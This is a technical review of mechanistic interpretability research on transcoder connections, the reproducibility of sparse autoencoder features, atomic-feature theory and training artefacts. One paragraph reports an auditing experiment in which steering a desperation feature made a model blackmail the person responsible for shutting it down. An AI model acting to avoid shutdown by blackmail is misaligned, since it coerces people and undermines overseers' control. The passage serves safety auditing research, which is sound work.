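For example, the model can complete "ACETYLCHOLINE" by predicting "E" after "IN". Yet the largest direct weight from "IN" promotes "utions", which never follows "IN" in the training data, so the weight can only make predictions worse. Its effectiveness is about a thousandth that of the best weights from "IN". Sorting by effectiveness moves "utions" far down the list and "E" up to second place, behind "T". Training can't easily remove the bad weight because 2.9 million parameters determine all 331 million virtual weights, so changing one changes others.

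Large virtual weights aren't always misleading. A feature for Chinese text has large weights to the pieces from which the model builds Chinese characters, and these are very helpful. Another feature fires on line breaks in code. Attention gives it similar input on other whitespace, but strong negative weights from those tokens keep it off. To detect such inhibitory connections, the team calculated what the feature's activation would have been without each weight, which avoids the blind spot in TWERA.

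The team then tried to reduce the model to its useful connections. Removing the least effective 70% of virtual weights raised the loss by only 0.01, from about 3.38, and removing 85% raised it by 0.07. But the remaining 15% of the 331 million weights is still about 50 million, or 17 times the number of parameters in the original model. In a random sample of 7,765 weights, 47.6% had a helpful effect on average, although many of these effects were tiny. The team estimates that keeping about 2.4% of the weights would preserve 90% of the total helpfulness, but that is still around 8 million weights for a one-layer model.

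So interference accounts for only part of the difficulty of reading global weights. Turner and colleagues suspect that a better filter would not produce a much sparser model with these units, and that researchers need different units. Some features in their transcoder had several meanings, so a better dictionary might help. Researchers can also train transcoders to have few connections from the start, but Turner and colleagues warn that making the weights sparse does not ensure that they preserve what the model does.

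### Two features for "green"

An incomplete list of connections could still be useful if it helped people predict what a feature does. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026) reports a preliminary experiment from May that tested this. When asked "What is the color of grass?", a model activated two CLT features in similar middle layers that seemed to mean "green". Both fired on the same token of the question, had similar top activating examples (coding contexts about the colour green) and promoted words related to green.

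Suppressing feature B changed the answer from "Green" to "Red", but suppressing feature A didn't change it. The researchers then used TWERA to rank the later features that each connects to. Feature A connected to features for writing colours as hex codes, such as #6dbe5b in web pages. Feature B connected to features for naming colours in several languages and in code, including one that promotes the word "green".

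The researchers used these connections to choose a new prompt on which feature A should affect the model's answer. When asked "What is the hex value of green?", the model normally answered 00FF00. With feature A suppressed, it answered 0000FF, which is blue. This successful prediction is good evidence for the revised label.

To see whether the approach works more generally, they collected ten groups of three to five features with similar descriptions. In each group, suppressing only one of the features changed the answer to a particular prompt. They asked Claude Opus 4.7 to rank the features from most to least likely to be that one, and varied the order in which it saw them. The score is

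$$\frac{\text{rank of the correct feature} - 1}{\text{number of features} - 1}$$

so 0 is perfect and random guessing would average 0.5.

| Information about each feature | Average score |
|---|---|
| Activating examples | 0.457 |
| Activating examples and promoted words | 0.446 |
| Activating examples and later features | 0.381 |
| All three | 0.355 |

The usual descriptions were barely better than guessing. Adding connections helped more than adding promoted words, but the improvement was modest. The score went from 0.457 to 0.381, which in a group of four means the correct feature's average rank went from 2.4 to 2.1. With ten groups, moving the correct feature from last place to first in just one of them would change the score by more than that.

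The researchers made the groups hard by choosing features that looked alike, so ordinary descriptions would probably do better on a typical set of features. But the test was easier than real use in another way, because every group contained exactly one right answer, while someone who looks up a feature in a catalogue doesn't know whether it has any effect on their prompt.

The researchers also tried the method in a safety scenario where an AI assistant learns that it will be shut down and has a chance to blackmail the person responsible. Claude Haiku 4.5 generally recognises this as a test and refuses to take part. Of several features related to desperation, only one had connections that suggested acting on desperation rather than discussing it, and it was the only one that made the model blackmail the person when turned up. Connections could therefore help auditors decide which features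 to examine first. As with other steering tests, this doesn't show that the model uses the feature without intervention.

### What a catalogue could say about connections

The two "green" features are a good argument for including connections in a dictionary. Their activating examples and promoted words didn't distinguish them, but the later features they affected did. Including connections also brings the dictionary closer to the circuit view, since part of a feature's meaning then comes from what it affects.

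A list of connections can show where a feature's influence might go, but it can't replace a graph for a particular prompt, because someone has to run the prompt to find out which connections matter. Feature A was active on the question about grass and had the same virtual weights as on the question about hex codes. Its main connections lead to features for writing hex codes, which are irrelevant to a one-word answer about grass.

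An entry would also be easier to trust if it gave the virtual weight and the usage ratio separately. A TWERA score of 2 could come from a weight of 2 and a ratio of 1, which means the features are strongly connected, or from a weight of 0.1 and a ratio of 20, which means the score mostly reflects how active the source was in the sample. The ratio would need to be recomputed for a different kind of text, and inhibitory connections would need a separate test.

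These connections are also all between features in one transcoder. If training a second transcoder produced different features, the first one's list of connections would not apply to it.

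## Do separately trained dictionaries find the same features?

Training a dictionary starts from random weights set by a number called the random seed, which researchers can change while keeping everything else the same. If a model has one true list of features and training recovers it, dictionaries trained with different seeds should contain the same features. Dictionaries of different sizes, or trained on different text, should at least overlap. Researchers have mostly tested this with SAEs, but transcoders have the same form and a similar loss, so their features may depend on the seed too.

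### How to count a match

Two dictionaries list their features in different orders, so researchers first have to pair the features up. They usually measure similarity by the cosine between two decoder columns, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for directions at right angles. A common threshold is 0.7, or an angle of about 45°, which is far above chance. In a space with 768 dimensions, like the residual stream of GPT-2-small, the best match for a random direction among 16,384 other random directions would have a cosine of about 0.15. But two directions with a cosine of 0.7 can still differ meaningfully, because only about half of one direction's squared length lies along the other.

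Another option is to correlate the activations of two features over many texts, because features that point in somewhat different directions can still fire on the same passages.

The count also depends on the rule for pairing. Suppose features $a_1$ and $a_2$ from one dictionary have these cosines with $b_1$ and $b_2$ from another:

| | $b_1$ | $b_2$ |
|---|---|---|
| $a_1$ | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| $a_2$ | 0.8 | 0.3 |

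If we match each feature to its nearest neighbour, $a_1$ and $a_2$ both match $b_1$, giving two matches. If each feature can have only one partner, the pairing with the highest total similarity joins $a_1$ to $b_1$ and $a_2$ to $b_2$, and only the first pair passes the threshold. An exclusive rule rejects any pair in which either feature has another partner above 0.7, so it gives no matches.

With real dictionaries, the choice between these rules often makes little difference, while the threshold and any extra conditions matter more. When Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, switched from nearest neighbours to one-to-one pairs, the two sets of matched features overlapped by 98%.

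Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, find the best one-to-one pairing of features twice, once with encoder rows and once with decoder columns. They count a feature as shared only if both pairings match it to the same feature and both cosine similarities are at least 0.7.

In *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026) applied this rule to SAEs for Gemma-2-2B trained on different amounts of data. They compared each one with an SAE trained on 500 million tokens. They also reported a looser count that ignored the cosines and included every feature for which the two pairings agreed on a partner. One of their designs, BatchTopK, works like a Top-k SAE but applies its limit to a whole batch of tokens instead of each token.

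| Training tokens | ReLU: same partner | ReLU: strict match | BatchTopK: same partner | BatchTopK: strict match |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 million | 76% | 28% | 67% | 2% |
| 25 million | 83% | 41% | 80% | 17% |
| 50 million | 85% | 47% | 83% | 29% |

So for the same two BatchTopK dictionaries, one could report that 67% of features have a counterpart, or only 2%. The looser count is hard to trust. One of the published pairs, with an average cosine between 0.4 and 0.6, matches a feature for medical topics with one for mathematical expressions and code. In another pair, with a cosine below 0.2, both features are number 2,782 in their dictionaries. That is unlikely unless the two runs started from the same weights, in which case some of the agreement may come from the shared start rather than the data.

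By 25 million tokens, the SAEs preserved the model's predictions nearly as well as the reference did, although they shared only 17% or 41% of its features under strict matching. Good reconstruction therefore doesn't show that a dictionary has settled on particular features. Ghosh and colleagues also prove that, as the data grows, dictionaries trained on a fixed fraction of it and on all of it approach the same features. But the proof assumes the point in dispute, that training finds a best dictionary and that all the best dictionaries contain the same features.

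### What happens when only the seed changes

Paulo and Belrose trained two Top-k SAEs with 32,768 features on the output of an MLP layer in Pythia-160M, using different random seeds but the same data in the same order. The two SAEs shared 42% of their features. Among nine SAEs, about 35% of the features in each appeared in none of the others. This proportion fell slowly as they added seeds, and the best-fitting curve levelled off above zero. Two SAEs with 131,072 features, trained on Llama 3 8B with different seeds, shared only 30%.

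Many of the unshared features have clear meanings. One fires on abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its label scored 0.87 out of 1 for predicting which passages activate it. The feature's partner in the other SAE fires on single characters inside longer words. A catalogue made from that SAE would probably lack an entry for these abbreviations.

Other SAEs are much more consistent. *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (Leask, Bussmann and colleagues, 2025) compared ReLU SAEs of equal size on GPT-2-small and found a match for 94% of features. Its matching rule was looser, since it used only decoder columns, but the design of the SAE also affects consistency. Gerasimov and colleagues tested this on the residual stream of GPT-2-small, with 16,384 features in each dictionary. They call a feature stable if it reappears in at least 95% of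 the other runs, and unstable if it reappears in at most 5%.

| Design | Active features per token | Variation explained | Stable | Unstable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 62 | 83.3% | 81.0% | 0.3% |
| JumpReLU | 58 | 88.4% | 62.0% | 3.4% |
| Top-k | 32 | 86.2% | 61.9% | 5.3% |
| Top-k | 64 | 89.2% | 52.2% | 9.8% |

The most stable design explains the least variation, so stability is a poor goal by itself. A dictionary with one feature, for the direction in which activations vary most, would be almost useless, even though it would be almost perfectly reproducible. With longer training, the share of unstable features in the Top-k design fell at first, then levelled off at about 8% after 10 billion tokens.

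### Unstable features in a stable region

For their main experiment, Gerasimov and colleagues trained 96 Top-k SAEs and measured how often each feature reappeared. The average rate was about 75%, but few features were close to it. Most reappeared in nearly every run, and a smaller group reappeared in almost none.

Labels for unstable features tend to describe spelling, such as words that start with "Tor". Stable features include ones that respond to the phrase "so as to" and to words about peace and calm. The word "substring" occurs in 39% of the labels for unstable features and 11% of those for stable ones. Given only the labels, GPT-5 identified a feature's group correctly 88% of the time.

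Unstable features also matter less for reconstruction. They fire on 0.18% of tokens on average, compared with 0.44% for stable features, so the team removed four times as many unstable features to compensate. Removing the stable features still did much more damage, both to the reconstruction and to the model's predictions when the reconstruction replaced the real activations.

A feature might fail to reappear because the new SAE missed that part of the activations, or because it divided the same part up differently. The three arrows in a plane, 120° apart, illustrate the second case. Suppose an SAE trained from another seed learns the same arrows rotated by 60°. Either set can reconstruct every point in the plane, but each new arrow is 60° from the nearest old one, a cosine of 0.5, so none match.

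Gerasimov and colleagues tested this idea on artificial data with 100 known features in 32 dimensions, 20 of them confined to a single plane. SAEs recovered the other 80 almost perfectly in every run, but the 20 reappeared only about a quarter of the time, even though different runs found similar planes.

In GPT-2-small, the unstable features occupy an effective 450 to 500 of the 768 dimensions, compared with about 620 for an equal number of stable features. A subspace that large would contain about 60% of the squared length of a random direction, so overlap between the full subspaces from different seeds would be weak evidence that they match. But the team also found good agreement when they compared only the most important dimensions of each subspace. A classifier trained to recognise unstable features by their directions in one SAE worked almost as well on another. This is decent evidence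 that unstable features from different seeds lie in the same region even though the individual features differ. The team doesn't claim that every unstable feature arises this way.

They also pooled features from several SAEs, removed near-duplicates and kept the 16,384 most reproducible. After brief training, this dictionary explained almost as much variation as an ordinary one. During that training, some features moved towards less reproducible directions, which suggests those directions help with reconstruction.

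### What larger dictionaries add

Changing the size of a dictionary is a harder test than changing the seed, since a larger dictionary has to contain something different. Leask and colleagues asked whether SAEs find canonical units, which they define as a unique and complete set of features that can't be broken down further.

A method called stitching tests completeness by inserting a feature from a larger SAE into a smaller one and measuring the change in reconstruction error. Suppose an activation has strength 2 along some direction and the small SAE reconstructs 1.8 of it, for a squared error of 0.04. If the inserted feature duplicates one already in the small SAE, it adds another 1.8, which brings the total to 3.6 and raises the error to 2.56. If the inserted feature covers something the small SAE missed, the error falls.

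"Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis" tests what happens to reconstruction error when features from a larger SAE are added to a smaller one, using eight SAEs on GPT-2-small with between 768 and 98,304 features. Adding features with no close match in the smaller SAE usually reduced the error, while adding those with a match usually increased it. The cosine similarity that best separated the two groups was about 0.7 for GPT-2 but 0.4 for Gemma-2-2B, so the right threshold can depend on the model.

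In an SAE with 1,536 features, 657 had no close match in an SAE with 768. Adding all 657 to the smaller SAE cut its error by almost 10%. One of these features fires on the phrase "make sure". The nearest features in the smaller SAE have cosine similarities of only about 0.3 with it, and that SAE's reconstruction gets considerably worse when the phrase appears.

Features that have a match are often narrower versions of an old feature, as in feature splitting. For example, Bricken and colleagues saw a feature for base64, a way of writing data as text, split into features for letters, digits and encoded text. But Leask and colleagues also found features similar to several old ones, which suggests that larger SAEs combine features as well as split them.

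Coloured shapes illustrate how SAEs of different sizes can learn different features. With three colours and three shapes, a small SAE can use six features, one for each colour and shape, and activate two for a blue square. An SAE with room for nine can give every combination its own feature and activate only one. The sparsity penalty favours the nine-feature solution, although "blue square" adds no information to "blue" and "square".

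To look for such combinations, the team trained a meta-SAE, which is an SAE trained on the decoder columns of another SAE. It represented the directions of 49,152 features using 2,304 meta-features, with about four active for each feature. A feature for Albert Einstein became a sum of meta-features for science, famous people, Germany, astronomy and a few other things, including words that start with a capital E. A feature for the Android operating system became a sum of meta-features for mobile phones, operating systems and Californian cities.

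When a language model was given only the labels of the active meta-features, it picked the right original feature from five options 73% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. But the four wrong options were random features, so labels that only hinted at the topic might often have been enough. The meta-SAE also explained only 55% of the variation in the directions. These results are good evidence that many directions share interpretable parts, but weaker evidence that the Einstein direction consists entirely of such parts.

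### The case for atomic features

Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026) argue in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* that a model could have a true list of features even though trained SAEs vary this much. All three also worked on the earlier defence of SAEs as tools for finding concepts nobody had named.

Their theory starts from a postulate. For every input $x$, the model's representation is exactly

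$$f(x) = \sum_{i=1}^{M} z_i(x)\,a_i$$

where the $a_i$ are fixed directions called atoms, and at most $K$ of the strengths $z_i(x)$ are above zero. The atoms must also be distinct enough. For some constant $\gamma > 0$, every list of strengths $v$ with at most $2K$ nonzero entries has to satisfy

$$\|Av\| \ge \gamma\,\|v\|$$

where $A$ is the matrix with the atoms as its columns. The limit is $2K$ because the difference between two descriptions with $K$ active atoms each can have that many nonzero entries. The condition therefore prevents two different descriptions from giving the same vector. The three arrows meet it if only one can be active at a time, but not if two can, because the strengths (1, 1, 1) add up to zero.

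The uniqueness theorem also assumes richness, meaning that every set of $K$ atoms occurs together in some inputs, with strengths that vary freely. No other dictionary can then describe every input exactly with fewer than $K$ active features, and no other dictionary of the same size can do so with $K$. A dictionary with fewer entries would need at least $2K$ active features for some inputs. Peng and colleagues give the example of someone who often sees a tree by a sidewalk and replaces the two words with one, "sidewalktree". To describe a tree alone, this person needs a second word meaning "no sidewalk", so the merged word doesn't shorten descriptions overall.

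A real SAE is likely to have far fewer features than there are atoms. The recovery principle concerns this case. If $p_i$ is the share of inputs on which atom $i$ is active, an SAE with $m$ features should recover the atom whenever

$$p_i \ge C \sum_{j > m} p_{(j)}$$

where $p_{(j)}$ is the share for the $j$-th most common atom and $C$ is a constant. The sum covers the atoms that would be left over if the SAE had learned the $m$ most common ones. In other words, SAEs recover the most common atoms first, and larger SAEs recover more of them. The result requires that the SAE allow $K$ active features, that its error be within a constant factor of the best possible, and that each atom sometimes occur without any given other atom.

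The guarantee covers few atoms. If an atom's frequency falls with the square of its rank, the number covered is proportional to $\sqrt{m}$, and $\sqrt{m}$ is only 64 for a dictionary of 4,096 atoms. In simulations, SAEs recovered a much larger share, so the experiments below test the general idea more than the exact theorem.

### Three predictions and their tests

The theory predicts that many features in a small SAE will reappear in every larger one, and that SAEs trained on different texts will share the features that are common in both sets of texts. It also predicts that a large enough SAE will contain both broad features and their narrower variants, so broad features lost through splitting should return as SAEs get larger.

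Peng and colleagues tested this on two embedding models, Nemotron and one from Google's Gemini family. An embedding model turns a whole text into a single vector, which a search engine can compare with the vectors of other texts. They trained SAEs of nine sizes, from 512 to 131,072 features, on about 90 million texts.

In the 4,096-feature SAEs, 73% of features for Gemini and 69% for Nemotron had matches at 0.7 in all five larger sizes. Comparing activations instead of directions gave 60% and 66%. Persistence was lower for features from larger dictionaries. At 32,768 features, it was 49% and 39%, even though these features needed matches in only two larger sizes.

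For the second prediction, they trained SAEs with 16,384 features on five collections of text. Any two SAEs shared between 26% and 59% of their features. As a baseline they used principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the directions along which data vary most. PCA directions mostly had no matches between collections, and at most 15% did. This shows that the overlap isn't automatic, but PCA is a weak baseline because its directions have to be at right angles to each other, and a small change in the data can rotate any that explain similar amounts of variation. A clustering method would have been a stronger baseline.

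To test whether broad features return, they searched each SAE for the feature that best identified a known category, such as words with a given first letter, cities on a given continent or species in a given family. Average scores were highest at one of the two largest sizes. This is partly expected because a larger dictionary has more features to search. The table gives more specific results for the letter "a", showing the share of words with each beginning that activated a broad "starts with a" feature.

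| Dictionary size | "ab" words | "ap" words | "as" words |
|---|---|---|---|
| 512 | 96% | 88% | 99% |
| 2,048 | 24% | 34% | 39% |
| 131,072 | 95% | 93% | 98% |

At a dictionary size of 2,048, the SAE has separate features for "ab", "ap" and "as", and each feature's direction includes some of the general "a" direction. Peng and colleagues call such mixtures molecules. At 131,072, the narrow features no longer include the general direction, and a single feature again covers the letter "a".

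However, the dip disappeared when the smaller SAEs could use as many active features as the largest ones. So splitting in this case seems to depend on the sparsity limit at least as much as on dictionary size.

### How strong is the argument for atoms?

The uniqueness theorem can't show that atoms exist, because it postulates that an exact sparse description exists. Peng and colleagues acknowledge this and say that a reader could take so strong a conclusion as a reason to doubt the postulate. The experiments support the postulate indirectly, but a weaker hypothesis might predict much the same results. Training puts features where they reduce the error most, so SAEs could find common patterns first even if the representation had no exact atoms.

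Richness is also a strong assumption. The coloured shapes violate it because no shape is both blue and red. If all blue squares have the same strengths of "blue" and "square", and likewise for the other combinations, nine combined features can describe every shape exactly, with one active feature per shape instead of two. If the strengths vary independently, a single "blue square" direction can't describe every blue square, because it fixes the ratio of "blue" to "square".

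Language has many concepts that can't occur apart, such as a city and the country it is in. Peng and colleagues prove a separate recovery result for simple hierarchies of this kind, but it covers only when features fire, not their directions. If the narrow atom $c$ is active only when the broad atom $p$ is, then for any $\lambda \ge 0$

$$z_p\,a_p + z_c\,a_c = (z_p + \lambda z_c)\,a_p + z_c\,(a_c - \lambda a_p)$$

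Both sides describe the same activation, and their features fire on the same inputs, but the narrow feature's direction depends on $\lambda$. This matters for circuits because virtual weights depend on that direction. Even if the theory is right, the data might determine when a narrow feature fires without determining what it connects to.

### How far do the two bodies of evidence conflict?

Some of the disagreement comes from reporting shares instead of counts. Peng and colleagues also trained Gemini SAEs from a second seed, with these results:

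| Dictionary size | Matched in the other seed | Unmatched |
|---|---|---|
| 512 | 470 (92%) | 42 |
| 4,096 | 3,564 (87%) | 532 |
| 32,768 | 17,856 (54%) | 14,912 |

Paulo and Belrose found that the share of matched features falls as the dictionary grows, which is why they say that SAEs seem to diverge with scale. But the number of matched features rises from 470 to nearly 18,000, as the recovery principle predicts.

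Gerasimov and colleagues found the same growth in a hidden layer of the text generator GPT-2-small. There, 43–45% of features were stable in dictionaries of 16,384, 32,768 and 65,536 features, so the number of stable features roughly quadrupled from the smallest dictionary to the largest. In a layer of Pythia-160M, however, the unstable share rose from 10% to 47% when the dictionary doubled from 32,768 to 65,536 features.

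The results on dictionary size are also more compatible than they look. Leask and colleagues find that many features of a large dictionary have no counterpart in a small one, and Peng and colleagues find that many features of a small dictionary survive in large ones. Both results would occur if a large dictionary kept every feature of the small one and added new ones.

The two teams disagree about which features are the compounds. Leask and colleagues think large SAEs combine the simpler features of small ones, such as "blue" and "square" into "blue square". Peng and colleagues think small SAEs mix atoms that large ones separate. In their example, one feature in a 4,096-feature SAE fires on the word "transform", electrical transformers and the Transformers films, which have separate features in the largest SAE.

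Both teams support their view by rewriting features from one dictionary as sums of features from another. If the directions in two dictionaries overlap, features from either can be rewritten using the other, so this doesn't show which set is more basic. Peng and colleagues also use the features of their largest SAE as stand-ins for atoms, which assumes part of what they want to show. Their better evidence is that the median cosine between features for words starting with "a" falls from 0.14 at 32,768 features to 0.01 at 131,072, as expected if molecules break up.

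Sparsity could explain the difference. The GPT-2 SAEs in the stitching experiments had 35 to 44 active features per token at every size, whereas Peng and colleagues raised the number from 32 to 128 as their dictionaries grew. The compounds in large GPT-2 dictionaries might come from too tight a limit on active features. Training a meta-SAE on large residual-stream dictionaries with looser limits would help settle this. If the atomic theory is right, their features should be harder to break down.

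However, loosening the limit on active features can also make features less consistent. In the GPT-2 experiments of Gerasimov and colleagues, raising the number of active features from 32 to 80 increased the unstable share from 5% to 12%. When Peng and colleagues allowed 128 active features in their 4,096-feature Gemini SAE, the share of features that persisted in all larger sizes fell from 73% to 59%.

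### Does the model use the stable features?

None of these matching rules measures how later layers use a feature. Two SAEs trained with the same loss also share the same biases. If the sparsity penalty favours a "blue square" feature, that feature may appear under every seed, even if the model processes colour and shape separately. Agreement between seeds can therefore rule out a chance result of one training run, but not a systematic effect of the method.

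There is good evidence that stable features depend on something GPT-2 learned, and not only on the training text. When Gerasimov and colleagues repeated their experiment on a copy of GPT-2 with random weights, stable features almost disappeared, although automated labels for the features could still score highly. Training may still have created a regular pattern in the activations that later layers use in some other way, for example by responding to several stable features as one.

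Removing stable features makes the model's predictions worse, so the predictions depend on the information those features carry. But the features' directions overlap, so this result doesn't establish that the model treats each feature as a unit.

The tests of the atomic theory provide even less evidence about whether models use the features. An embedding is an embedding model's final output, so no later layer uses it. The persistent features may describe how these models organise information, but they can't be steps towards a later result inside the model. Peng and colleagues suggest testing their predictions on residual streams next, where researchers could also check whether persistent features have more specific causal effects than other features.

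Instability also does not show that a model ignores the information. If different seeds divide the same region in different ways, later layers might use the region as a whole, and no single feature in it would be the right unit to study. In GPT-2-small, removing many unstable features together had only a modest effect on predictions on average. But unstable features often respond to spelling, which matters little for most predictions except in cases such as completing an acronym, where it matters a great deal. To find out whether a model uses such a region, researchers would have to intervene on the whole subspace during a task that requires the information in it.

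## How can a feature of the model be told from a product of the training method?

One way to recognise a product of the training method is to work out which patterns the loss would produce whatever the model was doing. In *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries*, Dorrell (2026) derived properties that any optimal sparse dictionary must have, regardless of where the activations come from. One is that no feature is active only when another is.

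### Why nested concepts get absorbed

Every dog is an animal, so a "dog" feature should be active only when an "animal" feature is. Suppose a model represents "animal" and "dog" with perpendicular directions $a$ and $d$ of length 1. On the word "dog", it adds both with strength 1, so the activation is $a + d$. A dictionary with the model's own two features reconstructs this activation by giving each feature a value of 1, and these values add up to 2 in the sparsity penalty.

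Suppose the dictionary's "dog" feature points along $(a + d)/\sqrt{2}$ instead. It can rebuild the same activation alone, with a strength of 1.41, while "animal" stays off. The reconstruction is just as good and the penalty is lower. Nothing changes for other animals. So a dictionary with features for "dog" and "animals other than dogs" has a lower loss, even though we assumed the model uses "dog" and "animal". This is called feature absorption, and Dorrell credits Chanin and colleagues with an earlier proof that it lowers the loss for nested concepts.

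Dorrell's condition covers any angle between the two features. For features 1 and 2 with an angle $\theta$ between their decoder columns, consider the quantity

$$\frac{z_2 - \bar z_2}{\bar z_2}$$

where $z_2$ is the activation of feature 2 on a token and $\bar z_2$ is its average over all tokens. In an optimal dictionary, $-\cos\theta$ must lie between the smallest and largest values that this quantity takes on tokens where feature 1 is off.

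Let feature 1 be "animal" and feature 2 "dog". Whenever "animal" is off, "dog" is off too, so the quantity is always −1. The condition then requires $\cos\theta = 1$, so the two features point the same way and are really one feature. After absorption, feature 1 becomes "animals other than dogs", and "dog" fires on tokens where feature 1 is off. If "dog" has activation 1 on 1% of tokens, its average is 0.01 and the quantity ranges from −1 to 99, so every angle is allowed. Feature splitting also satisfies the condition, because the narrower features rarely fire together.

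We can't infer much from the absence of nested features in a dictionary. The model might have no such hierarchy, or it might have one that the loss kept out of the dictionary.

Dorrell checked the condition on a public SAE for layer 8 of GPT-2-small. Among about 3,700 features that fired often enough to test, none of the 14 million pairs violated it on the kind of text used for training. The test is lenient in one respect, because a single token on which "dog" fires without "animal" would widen the allowed range from −1 alone to everything between −1 and 99. Violations did appear when Dorrell applied the SAE to other layers, and they increased with distance from layer 8. They also appeared on French and German Wikipedia and on computer code, but not on English Wikipedia. On French text, a feature for French loan words fired widely, including every time a certain grammatical feature fired.

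The condition is an easy way to detect that a dictionary doesn't suit the text someone is using it on. Meeting it isn't evidence that the features belong to the model, because the loss alone would produce the same result.

### What happens when too few features may fire

*Sparse but Wrong* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2025) shows that sparse autoencoders learn wrong features when researchers set the number of features that should fire per token too low. Researchers usually treat lowering this number as just a trade of accuracy for simplicity.

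For example, suppose concepts A and B have directions at right angles, each with strength 1, and an SAE may use only one feature per token. A is present on four out of five tokens that contain B. If the dictionary has the correct feature for B, the squared error is 1 on tokens with both concepts and 0 on tokens with B alone, for an average of 0.8. If the feature for B instead points halfway between A and B, the error is 0 on tokens with both and 0.5 on tokens with B alone, for an average of 0.1, so training will favour the mixture.

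Chanin and Garriga-Alonso trained SAEs on artificial data with five features, of which two were active on average. An SAE that could use two features per input learned all five exactly. They then started an SAE at this correct solution but allowed it only 1.8 features per input on average, and training moved it away from the solution. The learned versions of the other four features each gained a positive component of the first feature's direction if it tended to occur with them, and a negative component if it tended not to. Similarly, an SAE feature for French poetry in a language model might contain a small negative "Harry Potter" component, because the two topics rarely appear together.

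A larger test used 50 features, with 11 active on average. With L0 limited to five, the trained SAE had a squared error of 2.73, compared with 4.88 for the correct dictionary under the same limit. Researchers who rank SAEs by reconstruction error at a given L0 would therefore have rejected the correct dictionary. A limit of 18 also mixed some features together but left many intact. Starting with a high limit and lowering it to 11 during training produced the right features, whereas starting too low caused lasting errors.

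Nobody knows the right L0 for a language model. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso propose measuring the average absolute cosine between pairs of decoder columns, which rises when many features share the same components. In the artificial data, this average was lowest at the true L0 of 11. In SAEs with 32,768 features for Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.2-1B, it rose sharply when L0 fell below about 200, and the features were most useful for probing at a similar L0. Many public SAEs have an L0 below 100.

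In Gemma, the curve was nearly flat over a wide range, so this measure is better for detecting an L0 that is too low than for finding the right one. There may also be no single right L0, since at an L0 of 750 some Gemma features seemed to fire too often and others not often enough.

### Concepts that vary continuously

An SAE feature has one direction and can only be added in positive amounts. Some quantities don't fit this form, the simplest being one that can be either positive or negative.

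Dorrell reports that Sun and colleagues found SAE features in Gemma 2 that fire on 10–50% of tokens and come in pairs with opposite decoder directions. The pairs disappeared when they used an SAE that allows negative feature activations. Dorrell solved the one-dimensional case exactly. If a quantity is at its lowest value on more than half of the tokens, the best dictionary uses one feature for it. Otherwise it uses two, one for values above the median and one for values below. A catalogue would list the two features as separate concepts, although the model's activations contain a single quantity.

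Curved shapes lead to many more features. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso cite work by Engels and colleagues that found circular representations of some concepts in language models. Suppose a model places the seven days of the week evenly around a circle of radius 1, with Monday at 0° and Tuesday at about 51°. Four features pointing right, up, left and down could reconstruct every day. Reconstructing Tuesday would take 0.62 of "right" and 0.78 of "up", for a penalty of 1.40. A separate Tuesday feature would reduce the penalty to 1, so a dictionary with enough room will have seven features, one for each day.

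This may look like a success for days of the week, but a quantity that can take any value around the circle has no natural number of features. Dorrell shows that as a dictionary gets wider, the best solution has a separate feature for every direction that contains data. The number of features then depends on the size of the dictionary and is little evidence about the model.

A list of seven labels would also hide the circle. The decoder columns still contain that information, since neighbouring days have a cosine similarity of 0.62 and days further apart have lower ones. If the model computes "two days after Tuesday" by moving around the circle, it uses the whole plane as a unit, and researchers would have to study the seven features together to see this.

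### Training SAEs on random models

Another way to find products of the method is to apply it after removing what the model learned. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, trained SAEs on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on copies of them with random weights. Some copies kept the trained vector for each token, while others had random ones. As another control, they ran the trained model but gave every occurrence of a token a new random vector, so that the vector no longer identified the token.

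To score a feature's label, they marked tokens in a passage and asked a language model whether the feature fires on them. For the largest model, the scores for trained and random weights overlapped across the layers, while the control with new vectors scored close to chance. Reconstruction measures were also much closer between trained and random models than between either and the control. But label scores separated trained from random weights better in the smallest Pythia models, and Bricken and colleagues had earlier found a clear difference in a one-layer model.

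The structure of a transformer makes this result less surprising. Random layers add to the token's starting vector without removing it. If "Tuesday" always starts with the same vector, an SAE can find a feature that fires on "Tuesday", and a label such as "the word Tuesday" will score very well. Heap and colleagues also found that passing data through a random MLP can make the data easier to reconstruct from a few features.

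One measure did separate trained models from random ones. Heap and colleagues calculated the entropy of each feature's activation over different tokens. A feature that fires on only one word has an entropy of zero, and one that fires equally on eight words has an entropy of 3 bits. The average rose in later layers of trained models, as we would expect if features there respond more to meaning than to particular words, but it stayed low in random models. The loss of stable features in the random copy of GPT-2 is another difference between trained and random models. Heap and colleagues also cite a study of models trained on chess games, where SAEs extracted much more meaningful structure from trained models than from random ones.

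Heap and colleagues don't conclude that SAEs fail on trained models. They note that a random network still carries out a simple computation, since it passes on which token it received, and that an SAE might be describing this accurately. That seems right, but a dictionary can have a high average label score even if it contains nothing the model learned. The score therefore can't be used as evidence for learned features without a comparison to a random network.

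### Training SAEs with random parts

*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* keeps the trained model and randomises part of the SAE. In one version, the decoder columns stay fixed at their random starting values. In another, the encoder is random and training adjusts only the thresholds and the decoder. A milder version trains the decoder columns but keeps each one's cosine similarity with its random starting direction at 0.8 or above.

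The table shows results for BatchTopK SAEs on a middle layer of Gemma-2-2B, averaged over three seeds. In the editing test, researchers try to change one fact about a subject, such as the country Paris is in, without changing others, such as the language people speak there.

| SAE | Variation explained | Probing with one feature | Editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 85.2% | 0.721 | 0.720 |
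| Decoder stays near its random start | 78.5% | 0.659 | 0.728 |
| Random decoder | 57.0% | 0.692 | 0.554 |
| Random encoder | 47.5% | 0.638 | 0.641 |

According to the paper's summary, the baselines match trained SAEs, but that comparison uses whichever baseline does best on each test. No single baseline comes close to the trained SAEs on every test. Across three layers in two models, the trained SAEs explained significantly more variation in all 30 comparisons, and did significantly better in 21 of 30 on probing and 20 of 30 on editing.

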